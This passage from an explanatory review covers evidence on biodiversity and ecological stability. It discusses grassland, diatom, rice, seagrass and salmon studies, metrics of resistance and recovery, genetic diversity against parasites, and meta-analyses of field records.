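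*Nitrogen and CO2 enrichment interact to decrease biodiversity impact on complementarity* reports that adding nitrogen and carbon dioxide together weakened the effect of diversity in another Cedar Creek experiment, with 296 plots. Researchers randomly assigned 1, 4, 9 or 16 species within each combination of ordinary or added nitrogen and ordinary or raised carbon dioxide. This design separates the effect of fertiliser from that of diversity.

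Other hidden treatments are harder to remove. Guo (2011), in *Seed size- and density-related hidden treatments in common biodiversity experiments*, re-analysed four experiments and found that the richer plots had usually received more seeds, which accounted for part of their extra growth. At Cedar Creek, researchers sowed equal weights of seed, which can mean very different numbers of seeds. At Jena, they sowed 1,000 viable seeds per square metre in every plot, so the total weight of seed could differ between plots.

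Huston's argument therefore greatly weakens the 1994 study but does not explain the later results on productivity. The case against his argument is less complete for stability, because Loreau and Hector's method divides up yields, not their stability. The best direct check is a regression by Tilman and colleagues on the 168 plots. The number of species still predicted stability after they controlled for which plant groups were present, root mass and initial soil nitrogen. Legumes, the obvious candidates for a strong group, made plots slightly less stable.

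### Effects that take a decade to appear

In 2002, the Jena researchers sowed 74 main plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species from a pool of 60 local grassland plants. They also grew each species alone in a smaller plot. Wagg and colleagues analysed 17 years of harvests, sorted by species. During those years the site had several very dry and very wet years, and a major flood in 2013.

Productivity fell in all the plots, probably because the researchers removed the hay each year and added no fertiliser. It fell fastest in the monocultures and slowest in the plots with 16 species, so the advantage of the richer plots grew. Their advantage in stability, measured over successive five-year periods, also grew, though it seemed to level off after the first decade. The extra stability came from higher mean productivity rather than smaller fluctuations.

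Species fluctuated more asynchronously in plots with more species throughout the experiment. For the first decade, greater richness also made individual populations less stable, as at Cedar Creek, but this effect then faded. Complementarity between species was linked to asynchrony only in the last five years. Many experiments end after three or four years, which is too early to detect these later changes.

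Eisenhauer, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *The multiple-mechanisms hypothesis of biodiversity–stability relationships*, used the same plots to study what changes with age. They compared three patches in each plot: one with new soil and newly sown plants, one with old soil and newly sown plants, and one undisturbed since 2002. From 2017 to 2022, a period with two severe summer droughts, having more plant species made biomass steadier in all three. Biomass was less steady in new soil than in old soil, and having more species seemed to steady it less there, although this difference in effect could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

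Old soil may matter because pests and diseases build up where one plant species grows for years, while helpful fungi and bacteria build up under mixtures. Plots with more species can also reduce the disturbance itself. Eisenhauer and colleagues cite 18 years of temperature measurements from Jena, where the soil under more diverse vegetation was cooler in summer and warmer in winter. The difference was greatest on hot days and in dry years. In the simple averaging models, by contrast, the weather is the same however many species there are.

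If disease gradually weakens monocultures, part of the apparent benefit of diversity comes from the harm done by growing one species in the same ground for many years. A farmer who does this would also lose yield, but crop rotation might prevent the loss without mixing species. At Jena, however, productivity declined less at each higher level of species richness, so disease in monocultures cannot be the whole explanation.

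### Resistance to extreme weather

Temporal stability combines the response to a bad year with the recovery from it. Isbell and colleagues (2015) separated the two in a synthesis of 46 experiments that had varied the number of grassland plant species. During unusually wet or dry periods, productivity changed by about 50% in communities of one or two species and by about 25% in communities of 16 to 32. Stevens (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding grasslands*, considers the synthesis strong evidence that diversity makes grassland more resistant to climate events.

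Eisenhauer and colleagues set out the measures that Isbell used:

Resistance = normal yield / size of the change during the event

Recovery = size of the change during the event / distance from normal a year later

A meadow that normally yields 100 and falls to 75 in a drought has a resistance of 100/25 = 4. If it yields 93.75 the next year, it is still 6.25 short of normal, so its recovery is 25/6.25, also 4. In the synthesis, communities with the fewest species had a resistance of about 2, and those with the most had about 4.

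Isbell and colleagues found no such effect of richness on recovery. However, their formula, like the one Nie and colleagues used for Inner Mongolia, divides a plot's distance from normal during the event by its distance from normal a year later. Suppose two meadows normally yield 100, and a drought cuts one to 50 and the other to 90. A year later both yield 95. The first has a recovery of 50/5 = 10 and the second 10/5 = 2, although they are in the same state. Richer plots tend to change less during the event, so this measure can hide how close to normal they are afterwards.

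Short experiments have given mixed results. In one that Tilman and colleagues discuss, researchers imposed an eight-week drought on plots that differed in their number of species. All the plots lost about the same share of their biomass, but the plots with more species started with more biomass and so lost more in total. For example, if one plot fell from 100 to 70 units and a richer one fell from 200 to 140, the richer plot would lose twice as much but also have twice as much left. Some ecologists cite the experiment as evidence that diversity lowers resistance, while Tilman and colleagues read it as showing no effect. The richer plots had also been steadier over the four years before the drought.

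### Warming and the cost of fast growth

A disturbance can affect species-rich communities more, even in relative terms. Pennekamp and colleagues (2018) kept 690 small communities of ciliates, single-celled organisms that live in water, at different constant temperatures and sampled them 19 times over 40 days. Communities with more species had steadier total biomass over time but less resistance to warming. When the researchers combined the two measures into one score, overall stability was in some cases lowest at an intermediate number of species. Any such score depends on the weight given to each measure, and someone who fears heatwaves more than ordinary fluctuations would give resistance more weight.

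In *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much of a community's response to a disturbance comes from its species living together. They first grow each species alone, with and without the disturbance. From these results they calculate how the mixture would respond if each species reacted as it does alone. The net effect of biodiversity is the difference between the mixture's actual response and this prediction.

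Suppose an undisturbed mixture contains 60 units of biomass from species A and 40 from species B. When each species grows alone, warming halves the biomass of A and raises that of B by a quarter, so the predicted biomass of the warmed mixture is 30 + 50 = 80. Kunze and colleagues score a response as the disturbed biomass minus the undisturbed biomass, divided by their sum, which gives a predicted score of (80 − 100)/(80 + 100) = −0.11. The net effect at any moment is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the warmed mixture actually contains 90 units, its score is −0.05 and the net effect is +0.06. If it contains 70, its score is −0.18 and the net effect is −0.07. The full measure adds up these net effects over the whole experiment.

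The prediction already includes any benefit from B's growth making up for A's decline, so a net effect of zero means only that living together neither helped nor harmed the two species overall. The mixture can still be better than A alone, which would have lost half its biomass. The measure therefore leaves out part of what response diversity contributes.

Kunze and colleagues applied it to five species of diatoms, single-celled algae, from the North Sea. They grew each species alone, every pair, every group of four and all five together in 35 ml flasks for 30 days. Some flasks stayed at 17 °C. Others warmed steadily to 23 °C, fluctuated by 3 °C either way each day, or did both. Each combination of species and temperature had three flasks.

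The net effect was positive on average (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.45). It was largest for pairs of species and smaller for groups of four and five, contrary to what Kunze and colleagues had expected. Under steady warming, it became negative in the richer groups. Having more species also raised total biomass at a constant temperature, but this benefit shrank or reversed under most of the disturbances. Experiments in undisturbed conditions may therefore overstate the value of diversity under disturbance.

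Kunze and colleagues suggest that the richer groups may have done worse because of a trade-off between growth and resistance. Suppose a fast-growing alga yields 100 in normal conditions but only 40 when warmed, while a slow one yields 50 and 45. When warmed, a community of only the slow species loses 10%. If the fast species joins and takes over, the community loses 60% and ends up at 40, below the 45 that the slow species would have yielded alone. Huston's sampling effect here counts against diversity, because a richer group was more likely to include a species like the fast one. Each of the five diatoms was in 40% of the pairs but 80% of the groups of four.

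The trade-off can explain why a richer community loses more, but it doesn't by itself make the net effect negative. The prediction uses each species' share of the undisturbed mixture, so it already accounts for a sensitive species that dominates. For the net effect to be negative, the species must do worse together than alone. Kunze and colleagues think warming may have intensified competition. This is consistent with their simulations, in which strong competition between species with different preferred temperatures produced both positive and negative net effects.

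The peak at two species may not be reliable. The experiment had no groups of three and only one possible group of five. The scoring also treats growth above the undisturbed level as positive, and steady warming made some species grow more. In those cases, a positive net effect can mean that the community changed more, not less.

### What these experiments leave out

Researchers chose the species in all these communities at random, but species don't disappear at random. Overfishing removes large fish first, and fertiliser removes short plants. The experiments understate the harm of losing species if those most likely to disappear matter most in a drought, and overstate it if they matter least. Competition and local conditions have also had far longer to determine which species persist in natural communities than in a field sown 17 years ago.

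Researchers also have to keep the communities from changing on their own. When the Cedar Creek team stopped weeding parts of their plots, new species arrived, and both the number of species and total biomass rose more where few species had been growing, so those plots partly caught up with the more diverse ones. In another long-running experiment without weeding, diverse plots were sometimes stable and sometimes unstable.

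The largest of the plots described here was 20 metres square, and the smallest community lived in a few spoonfuls of water. Experiments that small can't capture the full effects of a fire or disease that spreads across a landscape. The species were nearly all plants or microbes, and researchers rarely varied the number of herbivores or predators along with them, so the experiments provide little evidence about the food webs in May's theory. Most of the disturbances were droughts, floods or changes in temperature.

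The 70% gain in stability at Cedar Creek is relative to the average monoculture, but a farmer with a few years of records could choose the steadiest species and sow only that. Many of the species-rich plots outgrew the most productive monoculture, but this does not show that they were also steadier than the steadiest one.

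## Experiments that vary genetic diversity

A seagrass meadow covering a whole bay can consist of a single plant species, but its shoots may belong to one genotype (a particular set of genes) or to dozens. Experiments on genetic diversity test whether differences within a species protect it the way differences between species can protect a grassland.

Researchers vary genetic diversity by sowing mixtures of crop varieties, each nearly uniform, or by planting or rearing several clones together. They also compare inbred lines with outbred ones, or the offspring of a female that mated once with those of a female that mated with several males. With populations of molecules or microbes, they can let mutations build up for many generations and then test the population on a new task.

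These methods also have hidden treatments. Inbreeding makes the members of a population more alike, but it often weakens them too, so an inbred population may fall ill because its members are weak rather than because they are alike. Weakness can also bias the result the other way. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) includes an experiment in which inbreeding made wild gourds poorer plants and so reduced a disease that insects carry. Mixtures of clones avoid this problem but are still subject to Huston's sampling effect, because a mixture may include an exceptionally tough clone.

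### Rice mixtures in Yunnan

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports the best-known experiment, in which researchers worked with farmers in Yunnan, China, to plant mixtures of rice varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. The main threat was rice blast, a fungal disease. According to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, the farmers interplanted glutinous rice, which is valuable but susceptible to blast, with resistant hybrid rice. Control plots contained one variety each.

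Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in monoculture, and those varieties, though not the whole harvest, yielded 89% more. Less disease may not explain all of that gain, because the glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids and may have caught more light in the mixtures. By the end of the second year the farmers had stopped using fungicides, according to ECHO, an organisation that supports agricultural development. Gibson and Nguyen cite syntheses across many crops in which mixtures yielded only about 2 to 4% more than single varieties on average, though the gain was larger where parasites were common.

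A simple process called dilution can greatly reduce disease. Suppose each diseased plant releases enough spores to infect four others if every plant around it is susceptible. One field has 100,000 susceptible plants, and another has 50,000 susceptible and 50,000 resistant plants, thoroughly mixed. Equal numbers of spores blow into the two fields, but in the mixed field half of them land on resistant plants and die. The same happens in every later round of infection.

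| Round of infection | New cases in the uniform field | New cases in the mixed field |
|---|---|---|
| First arrivals | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 160 | 20 |
| 3 | 640 | 40 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 80 |

In the fourth round, the disease infects 2.56% of the susceptible plants in the uniform field and 0.16% of those in the mixed field. This 94% reduction is as large as the one in Yunnan, even though only half the plants in the mixed field are resistant. If only a fifth of the plants were susceptible, each diseased plant would infect 0.8 others on average and the outbreak would die out. But the mixed field's advantage shrinks if the season is long enough for the fungus to reach most susceptible plants in both fields.

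A row of resistant plants between two susceptible rows can also act as a barrier, catching spores that the wind would otherwise carry across. But most spores land close to the plant that released them, so if the farmer plants the two varieties in separate large blocks, the disease spreads through the susceptible block almost as it would through a uniform field.

*Pathogen effectors and plant immunity* adds a third possibility.

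The Yunnan trial paired varieties from the two main subspecies of rice, japonica and indica. A study of the blast fungus proposes that strains specialised on one subspecies did less damage to the other. If so, each variety would have diluted the strains that threatened its neighbour.

### Parasites in other species

Crop diseases might be a special case, so Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, pooled 67 effect sizes from 23 studies of hosts other than crops. Parasites generally did worse in more diverse host populations. Gibson and Nguyen convert the average effect to a reduction of 0.35 standard deviations. Diversity protected hosts against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not against macroparasites, such as lice. The size of the effect differed between field and laboratory. How the hosts reproduced,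 how many host species a parasite could infect, and how diverse the parasites were made no clear difference.

Gibson and Nguyen's larger synthesis covers 102 studies, including crops and surveys of wild populations. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) combined the data on animals and bacteria from both syntheses. The table gives the difference in parasitism between diverse and uniform populations, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less parasitism in the diverse populations.

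| Evidence | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops (Gibson and Nguyen) | 8 | −1.95 | −3.64 to −0.25 |
| Experiments on other hosts (Gibson and Nguyen) | 25 | −0.42 | −0.77 to −0.07 |
| Surveys of wild populations (Gibson and Nguyen) | 22 | −0.17 | −0.62 to 0.28 |
| Animals and bacteria, all settings (Paplauskas) | 48 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.02 |

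Only eight of the 55 crop studies reported the standard deviations needed to calculate this measure. Across all 55, mixtures had about half as much parasitism as monocultures. In the experiments on other hosts, diversity reduced parasitism by about 20%. The syntheses share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent syntheses would be.

The surveys of wild populations found strong correlations between diversity and parasitism in both directions, which averaged out to almost zero. Diversity may still protect wild hosts. Parasites that specialise in the most common type of host give rare types an advantage, so heavy parasitism can itself make a population more diverse. A survey would then find the most parasites in the most diverse populations, even if those populations would have suffered more without that diversity.

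Paplauskas found a clear benefit of genetic diversity only against parasites that infect a single host species. This is plausible because dilution works only if some hosts resist the parasite, and a parasite with many host species may be able to infect more genotypes. The estimates for parasites with several host species also suggested a benefit, but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Neither earlier synthesis found that host range mattered, so the question remains open.

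Diversity might also make outbreaks more predictable. If a parasite strain can infect half of all host genotypes, some uniform populations will be wholly susceptible and others immune, while mixed populations will all be partly susceptible. Paplauskas found no such effect overall. Among parasites of a single host species, outbreaks tended to be more predictable in diverse host populations than in uniform ones when the parasites were genetically uniform, and less predictable when the parasites were diverse. However, 88 of the 89 effect sizes for uniform parasites came from laboratories, and most of those for diverse parasites came from the field, so the setting may explain the difference.

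### Seagrass, geese and a heat wave

Two experiments on eelgrass, a seagrass, tested how genetic diversity affects its response to other disturbances. In *Genetic diversity enhances the resistance of a seagrass ecosystem to disturbance*, Hughes and Stachowicz (2004) planted 24 plots of one square metre in Bodega Bay, California, with one, two, four or eight genotypes and the same number of transplants in each plot. They also balanced the treatments so that plants in the diverse plots were no less inbred than the others.

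For the first few months, apart from some losses just after transplanting, diversity made no detectable difference to the number of shoots, the nutrients in the sediment or the animals living on the plants. Then migrating geese arrived and ate up to 76% of the shoots. Plots with more genotypes kept more of their shoots and returned to their earlier density sooner, but their shoots did not regrow any faster.

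In Bodega Bay, diversity improved resistance, so the more diverse plots had less to regrow and returned to normal sooner. Suppose two plots have 60 shoots each, and the geese leave 40 in one and 20 in the other. If both then gain 10 shoots a month, the first recovers in two months and the second in four, although they regrow at the same rate. Recovery time alone therefore can't show whether a plot regrew faster or lost less.

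Hughes and Stachowicz could not fully rule out a sampling effect, but no tough genotype had taken over. Three months after the grazing, samples of 20 shoots from the eight-genotype plots still contained more than six genotypes on average.

For *Ecosystem recovery after climatic extremes enhanced by genotypic diversity* (2005), Reusch, Ehlers and colleagues planted one, three or six eelgrass genotypes together in plots in the Baltic Sea. A heat wave in the summer of 2003 warmed the water above 25 °C. *Genetically diverse populations resist global warming* (Reusch 2004) reports that the more diverse plots recovered faster and had more shoots and biomass. A plot can recover faster because it lost less, as the example of the two plots shows, so this result is compatible with the Californian one.

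Ehlers, Worm and Reusch (2008) then controlled the temperature in tanks for five months, which removed the uncertainty about what else happened in the sea that summer. Warming greatly reduced the number of shoots, and genotypic diversity increased it. However, higher density alone does not show resistance to heat, because a diverse tank can have more shoots at both temperatures and still lose the same share of them to warming.

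Experiments that count variants of individual genes, rather than whole genotypes, give less consistent results. *Entangled effects of allelic and clonal (genotypic) richness* reports that plots of a related seagrass with more gene variants survived a bloom of algae better, but that the number of variants had no clear effect on recovery after ten months. This again suggests that diversity helps with resistance. *Genetic Diversity Enhances Restoration Success by Augmenting Ecosystem Services* reports denser seagrass in more diverse plots even without any obvious stress, so the benefit is not always confined to disturbances.

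Populations with low diversity can also recover well. *Highly Disturbed Populations of Seagrass Show Increased Resilience but Lower Genotypic Diversity* describes one such case. Repeated disturbance may have removed the genotypes that coped badly, leaving a less diverse population that is well suited to that disturbance.

### Hidden variation and new tasks

To survive geese or a hot summer, a population needs genotypes that can already cope. To adapt to a lasting change, it may also need new mutations, and the models of Wagner and of Draghi and colleagues predict that hidden variation can help a population reach them. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011) tested this with ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. They compared populations that had a lot of hidden variation with populations that had little. When they moved both to a new chemical environment, the populations with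 more hidden variation adapted six times faster, according to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar test with a fluorescent protein in bacteria. The researchers first let the protein accumulate mutations that did not affect its function, then selected for a change of colour from yellow to green. Here too, this hidden variation helped the populations evolve the new colour.

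The starting genotype can also determine how far adaptation goes. Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, took four natural versions of the same enzyme and selected each for the same new function. One version initially performed poorly but ended up significantly better than the other three, so keeping only the best initial performer would have eliminated it.

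Adaptation can reduce robustness, however. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, found that a ribozyme population became less robust to mutation as it adapted, mainly because a less robust genotype spread through it.

Animals are harder to study over many generations, but flour beetles breed quickly. Deepa Agashe reported in 2009 that genetic variation stabilised beetle populations in both a familiar habitat and a new one. Laboratory beetles are used to wheat flour, while corn flour is new to them and less nourishing, as *Intraspecific competition reduces niche width in experimental populations* explains. Since the benefit also appeared in the familiar habitat, adaptation to a new food cannot be the only reason for it.

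### When extra variation does harm

Mutation supplies the variation in these experiments, but most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The resulting loss of fitness is the mutation load. Suppose each offspring carries U new harmful mutations on average, scattered at random. A share e^(−U) of offspring then carry none. In a large asexual population at equilibrium, individuals without harmful mutations must leave enough extra offspring to make up for those that acquire one. This requires

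Average fitness = e^(−U) × fitness of individuals without harmful mutations

If U is 0.1, the population loses about 10% of its potential fitness, and if U is 1, it loses 63%. In the long run, this loss doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because milder mutations spread to more individuals before selection removes them. If an individual without harmful mutations leaves 10 surviving offspring, the average number of surviving offspring falls below one once U exceeds 2.3, and the population shrinks. Raising the mutation rate therefore adds diversity but lowers average fitness. The fluorescent-protein experiment largely avoided this loss by accumulating mutations that did not harm the protein's original function.

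Crossing distant populations can also do harm, which biologists call outbreeding depression. Suppose food peaks in March in one lake and in May in another, and the fish in each lake spawn at the peak. Hybrids that spawn in April would miss the peak in both lakes. Crossing can also separate genes that work well only together, and the damage may not appear until the second generation, when the hybrids' offspring inherit new combinations. But crossing often restores the vigour of inbred populations, so the net effect depends on how inbred and how different the two populations are. A mixture of crop varieties avoids the risk if farmers sow fresh seed of each variety every year, because this keeps the varieties genetically separate.

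Parasites can also adapt to the mixture. Suppose a field contains four varieties in equal numbers, each with a different resistance gene. A strain that overcomes one gene can infect a quarter of the plants, while a strain that overcomes all four can infect every plant. The mixture therefore favours the strain it cannot protect against, unless overcoming all four genes greatly reduces that strain's fitness.

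Rice growers in Niigata, Japan, deal with this by changing the mixture. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the growers planted 94,000 hectares in 2005 with a blend of nearly identical lines that carry different resistance to blast. Researchers monitor which strains of the fungus are spreading and adjust the blend to match. Much of the protection therefore depends on replacing lines in time.

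Genetic diversity seems to cause harm only rarely in controlled experiments, at least where disease is concerned. Gibson and Nguyen found that diversity rarely increased parasitism in the experiments they pooled, but they cite exceptions even among crops. In a synthesis of 11 studies of a rust disease in wheat, mixtures had 28% less disease than monocultures on average, but some mixtures had more.

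### Diversity in the trait that matters

ECHO reports that some of the rice combinations Zhu and colleagues tried did not control blast. A mixture can't dilute susceptible plants with resistant ones if all its varieties are susceptible to the same strain, as with the five wheat varieties with one defeated gene. The need for varieties that differ in resistance may explain why diversity protects crops so much better than other hosts. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers already knew how well each variety resisted the parasite. Gibson and Nguyen note that in 22 of the 25 experiments on other hosts, researchers assembled the populations without knowing this. Those populations were genetically diverse, but their members may not have differed in resistance.

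Knowing the varieties also lets researchers plant a larger share of resistant plants in the mixture. Unequal mixtures reduced parasitism more than equal ones, and over half of the unequal ones contained mostly resistant varieties. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity therefore comes from resistance. In Yunnan, farmers could probably have avoided most blast by planting only the resistant hybrids, but the mixture let them also grow and sell glutinous rice, a valuable variety that does badly alone.

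Crops also differ from the other hosts in ways unrelated to the researchers' knowledge. They are all plants, while most of the other hosts were animals, and breeders often rely on single genes with large effects to make them resistant. A fairer test would use one host species and one parasite. Some populations would combine genotypes known to differ in resistance, while others would combine the same number of genotypes that differ only in traits unrelated to resistance. All the populations would have the same average resistance. If diversity protects only through differences relevant to the threat, the second group should do no better than single-genotype populations do on average.

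## Field records, historical collapses and meta-analyses

Nobody assigns the number of species in a river or a forest, and the conditions that let many species live together may also keep their total steady. But field records can cover whole fisheries and countries over decades.

### Salmon in Bristol Bay

Sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, return from the sea to spawn where they hatched, so they form several hundred partly separate populations. Sockeye in streams less than a mile apart can differ genetically, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*. Schindler and colleagues (2010) analysed five decades of records from the bay and found that the coefficient of variation of the total return was 41 to 77% lower than those of individual stocks. They estimated that a single homogeneous population would have varied 2.2 times as much as the real total.

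By the averaging formula, a 2.2-fold reduction corresponds to an effective number of 2.2², or about 5. Several hundred populations therefore steadied the total about as well as five equal, independent ones would have. An average correlation of 0.2 between populations is enough to explain this.

The benefit to the fishery is larger, because managers close it only in the worst years. Scientific American reports a prediction that a homogeneous population would force a closure every two or three years instead of about once in 25. If returns followed a bell curve, making them 2.2 times as variable would close the fishery in only about one year in five, so the prediction probably depends on the assumed distribution of returns.

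The Sacramento River in California offers a rough comparison for a homogeneous Bristol Bay, which nobody has observed. According to InvestigateWest, young Bristol Bay sockeye enter the sea over several months, while the Sacramento's Chinook salmon, which hatcheries and dams have made less diverse, all leave within a few weeks. If the sea is short of food in those weeks, most of that year's fish die. Ocean conditions were exceptionally poor in 2005, and so few adults returned in 2008 and 2009 that managers closed the fishery. Greater diversity would have brought back enough fish to keep it open only if the portfolio effect had been as large as possible.

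In *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found that more than 90% of Chinook populations in the Snake River basin became more synchronised with one another over 40 years, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no systematic change. Hatchery rearing in the Snake River basin increased over the same period. This pattern fits the idea that human activity erodes the portfolio effect, but the comparison is between two species in very different rivers.

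Diversity may also slow growth in the short run. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, compared nine Bristol Bay salmon populations, some of which varied more than others in how many years their members spent in fresh water and at sea. Populations with more varied life histories tended to grow more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods, and their growth rates fluctuated less. Bet-hedging follows the same pattern, giving up some growth in good years to avoid disaster in bad ones.

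The portfolio effect is much weaker in some other salmon. *Unnatural selection of salmon life histories in a modified riverscape* examines a heavily altered river where young salmon migrate early as fry, late as smolts, or at a stage in between. The table gives approximate results for the actual population and for three hypothetical ones, each with a different type as the only survivor.

| Young fish that survive | Adults per year | Coefficient of variation |
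|---|---|---|
| All three types | 2,650 | 1.06 |
| Intermediate migrants only | 1,380 | 1.10 |
| Smolts only | 790 | 0.88 |
| Fry only | 500 | 1.32 |

Adding fry and smolts to the intermediate migrants nearly doubled the number of adults but reduced their variability by only 4%. A population of smolts alone would have been the steadiest, but 70% smaller. The larger, slightly less steady population is better for a fishery that needs a minimum catch.

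Nearby populations can also differ in how much they steady their combined total. *Population dynamics of Pinfish in the eastern Gulf of Mexico (1998-2016)* reports that a single homogeneous population of this small coastal fish would have been 42% more variable than the total across four estuaries. The figure was 35% for the two northern estuaries but only 5% for the two southern ones. If the populations in each pair were equal in size and variability, those figures would imply a correlation between them of about 0.1 in the north and 0.8 in the south.

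### Six groups of species in Finland

Salmon records concern diversity within a species. Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Taxa Analysis of Long-Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity-Stability Relationship*, studied diversity between species, using monitoring data on six groups of organisms across 1,200 km of Finland. For each site, they used records spanning 15 to 20 years to calculate how stable the group's total abundance was over time.

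Rodrigues and colleagues compared stability with the number of species and with two other measures of diversity. Functional dispersion is the average distance of species from the community's average traits, with common species counting for more. Evolutionary distance is how distantly related the species are, which may reflect unmeasured traits. The table gives the measure they single out for each group.

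| Group | Sites | Species | Measure of diversity | Correlation with stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 52 | 480 | Number of species | 0.55 |
| Butterflies | 27 | 82 | Number of species | 0.51 |
| Phytoplankton (floating algae) | 119 | 163 | Evolutionary distance | 0.29 |
| Large mammals | 1,114 | 20 | Number of species | 0.26 |
| Small mammals | 50 | 20 | Evolutionary distance | 0.26 |
| Birds | 40 | 159 | Functional dispersion | 0.20 |

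All the correlations are positive, but most are modest, and some of the links Rodrigues and colleagues tested were not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in stability between sites, and one of 0.26 for about 7%. Choosing a different measure for each group also makes the overall pattern look stronger than using the same measure for all of them would.

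To find out how diversity might steady the total, Rodrigues and colleagues split stability into two parts:

Stability of the total = average stability of the populations × asynchrony

Asynchrony here is the sum of the species' standard deviations divided by the standard deviation of their total. In the earlier example of four independent species, each with a stability of 2, asynchrony is 50/25 = 2, so the total has a stability of 2 × 2 = 4.

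Rodrigues and colleagues found no direct link between the number of species and asynchrony in any group, although the portfolio effect should work through asynchrony. Among butterflies and large mammals, sites with more species had steadier populations, the reverse of Cedar Creek, where individual species fluctuated more in plots with more species. Among birds, more varied traits went with greater asynchrony. Communities of fast-living species, which grow quickly and die young, tended to be steadier among birds and moths, but among phytoplankton the slower-living communities were steadier.

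The Finnish results also illustrate confounding, in which a third factor affects both diversity and stability, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Functional diversity and stability both tend to be higher in the warmer south. Rodrigues and colleagues included summer or winter temperature in their models to allow for this, but southern sites may also differ in food supply and habitat.

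The number of animals counted could be another confounder. A yearly catch of about 100 moths will vary by about 10% through chance alone, while a catch of about 10,000 will vary by about 1%. The larger catch will also contain more species, so a site with more moths could look both more diverse and more stable. Rodrigues and colleagues do not expect structured biases in their data. They adjusted the counts for trapping effort, but this does not remove chance variation from small catches.

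### Recovery at 69 sites

The broadest test of recovery in land plants found no general benefit from diversity. In *No general support for functional diversity enhancing resilience across terrestrial plant communities*, Lipoma, Kambach and colleagues (2024) combined 26 studies covering 69 sites and 8,181 plot observations, mostly in Europe and the Americas. The disturbances included fire, logging, mowing, floods and unusually wet or dry years. They defined resilience as the recovery of either biomass and similar quantities or the mix of species.

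At each site, they correlated each plot's diversity before the disturbance with how well it recovered. For example, if the burned plots with the most varied plants regrew best, that site's correlation would be positive. They then transformed the correlations to make them suitable for pooling and averaged them across sites.

Lipoma and colleagues tested seven properties of the vegetation. Five measured its variety, including the number of species and functional dispersion, and two measured how much small or fast-growing plants dominated. Only functional dispersion had a significant average relationship with recovery, and it was negative. When they separated the ecosystems by type, the negative relationship appeared in the recovery of biomass in woody ones. In grassland and other herbaceous vegetation, biomass recovered better where species that take up resources quickly dominated.

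The negative result may arise because the species able to recolonise a burned or logged site don't replace all the biomass of those that died. It could also be due to chance, since seven independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 30% chance of producing at least one. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a general benefit than for general harm.

Real effects can also exist in particular places even when the average is near zero. The relationships varied widely between sites, and some changed sign with the type of ecosystem, the length of the study and the measure of recovery. For example, one measure of trait variety in woody vegetation was positively related to biomass recovery in boreal and Mediterranean forests but negatively related to it in temperate ones.

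Several features of the data could hide a benefit of diversity. Some studies ended before the plants had recovered. Trait data covered only 61% of the species, and Lipoma and colleagues had none on the ability to resprout, which may matter most after a fire. Buried seeds and surviving roots can also determine what grows back, regardless of how varied the vegetation was before. Some studies measured recovery without accounting for how much each plot had initially lost, so their results partly reflect resistance.

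The meta-analysis contradicts the experiments less than its title might suggest. Isbell and colleagues also found that more species improved resistance to extreme weather but not recovery from it. The Finnish study also used functional dispersion and found some benefits, but for temporal stability in animals rather than recovery in plants.

Lipoma and colleagues also tried to reduce publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish positive results. If ten teams study the same question and only the three that find a benefit publish, a meta-analysis of their papers will find a benefit too. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis had not reported how diversity was related to recovery, so Lipoma and colleagues calculated the correlations themselves from the original data. This made a study's availability depend less on whether it had found a benefit from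 diversity. But they obtained the necessary data for only 26 of the 82 suitable studies they identified, and those 26 may not be typical.

### Algae and the animals that eat them

The Finnish study examined each group separately, but some groups eat others. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing diversity–stability relationships within versus between aquatic producers and consumers*, analysed records of algae and invertebrates from 97 lakes, streams, estuaries and marine sites, spanning 3 to 43 years. They measured the diversity of genera (groups of closely related species) with the inverse Simpson index, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This is the same effective number used earlier for species with unequal shares.

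| | Total abundance of algae | Total abundance of invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Where algae were more diverse | No clear difference in stability | Less stable |
| Where invertebrates were more diverse | Less stable | More stable |

Among invertebrates, greater diversity was associated with more asynchrony and steadier populations. Among algae, it was also associated with more asynchrony but with less steady individual populations, and the two effects cancelled out. Greater diversity in either group was associated with less steady populations in the other.

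Zhou and colleagues suggest that more diverse invertebrates may graze algae more thoroughly and so make the algae fluctuate more. Diverse algae may include more kinds that are hard to eat, which would make the food supply less reliable for invertebrates. The study did not test these explanations directly. If they are right, adding species to one level of a food web could make that level more stable but the level above or below it less stable, so the stability of one level would be a poor guide to that of the whole web.

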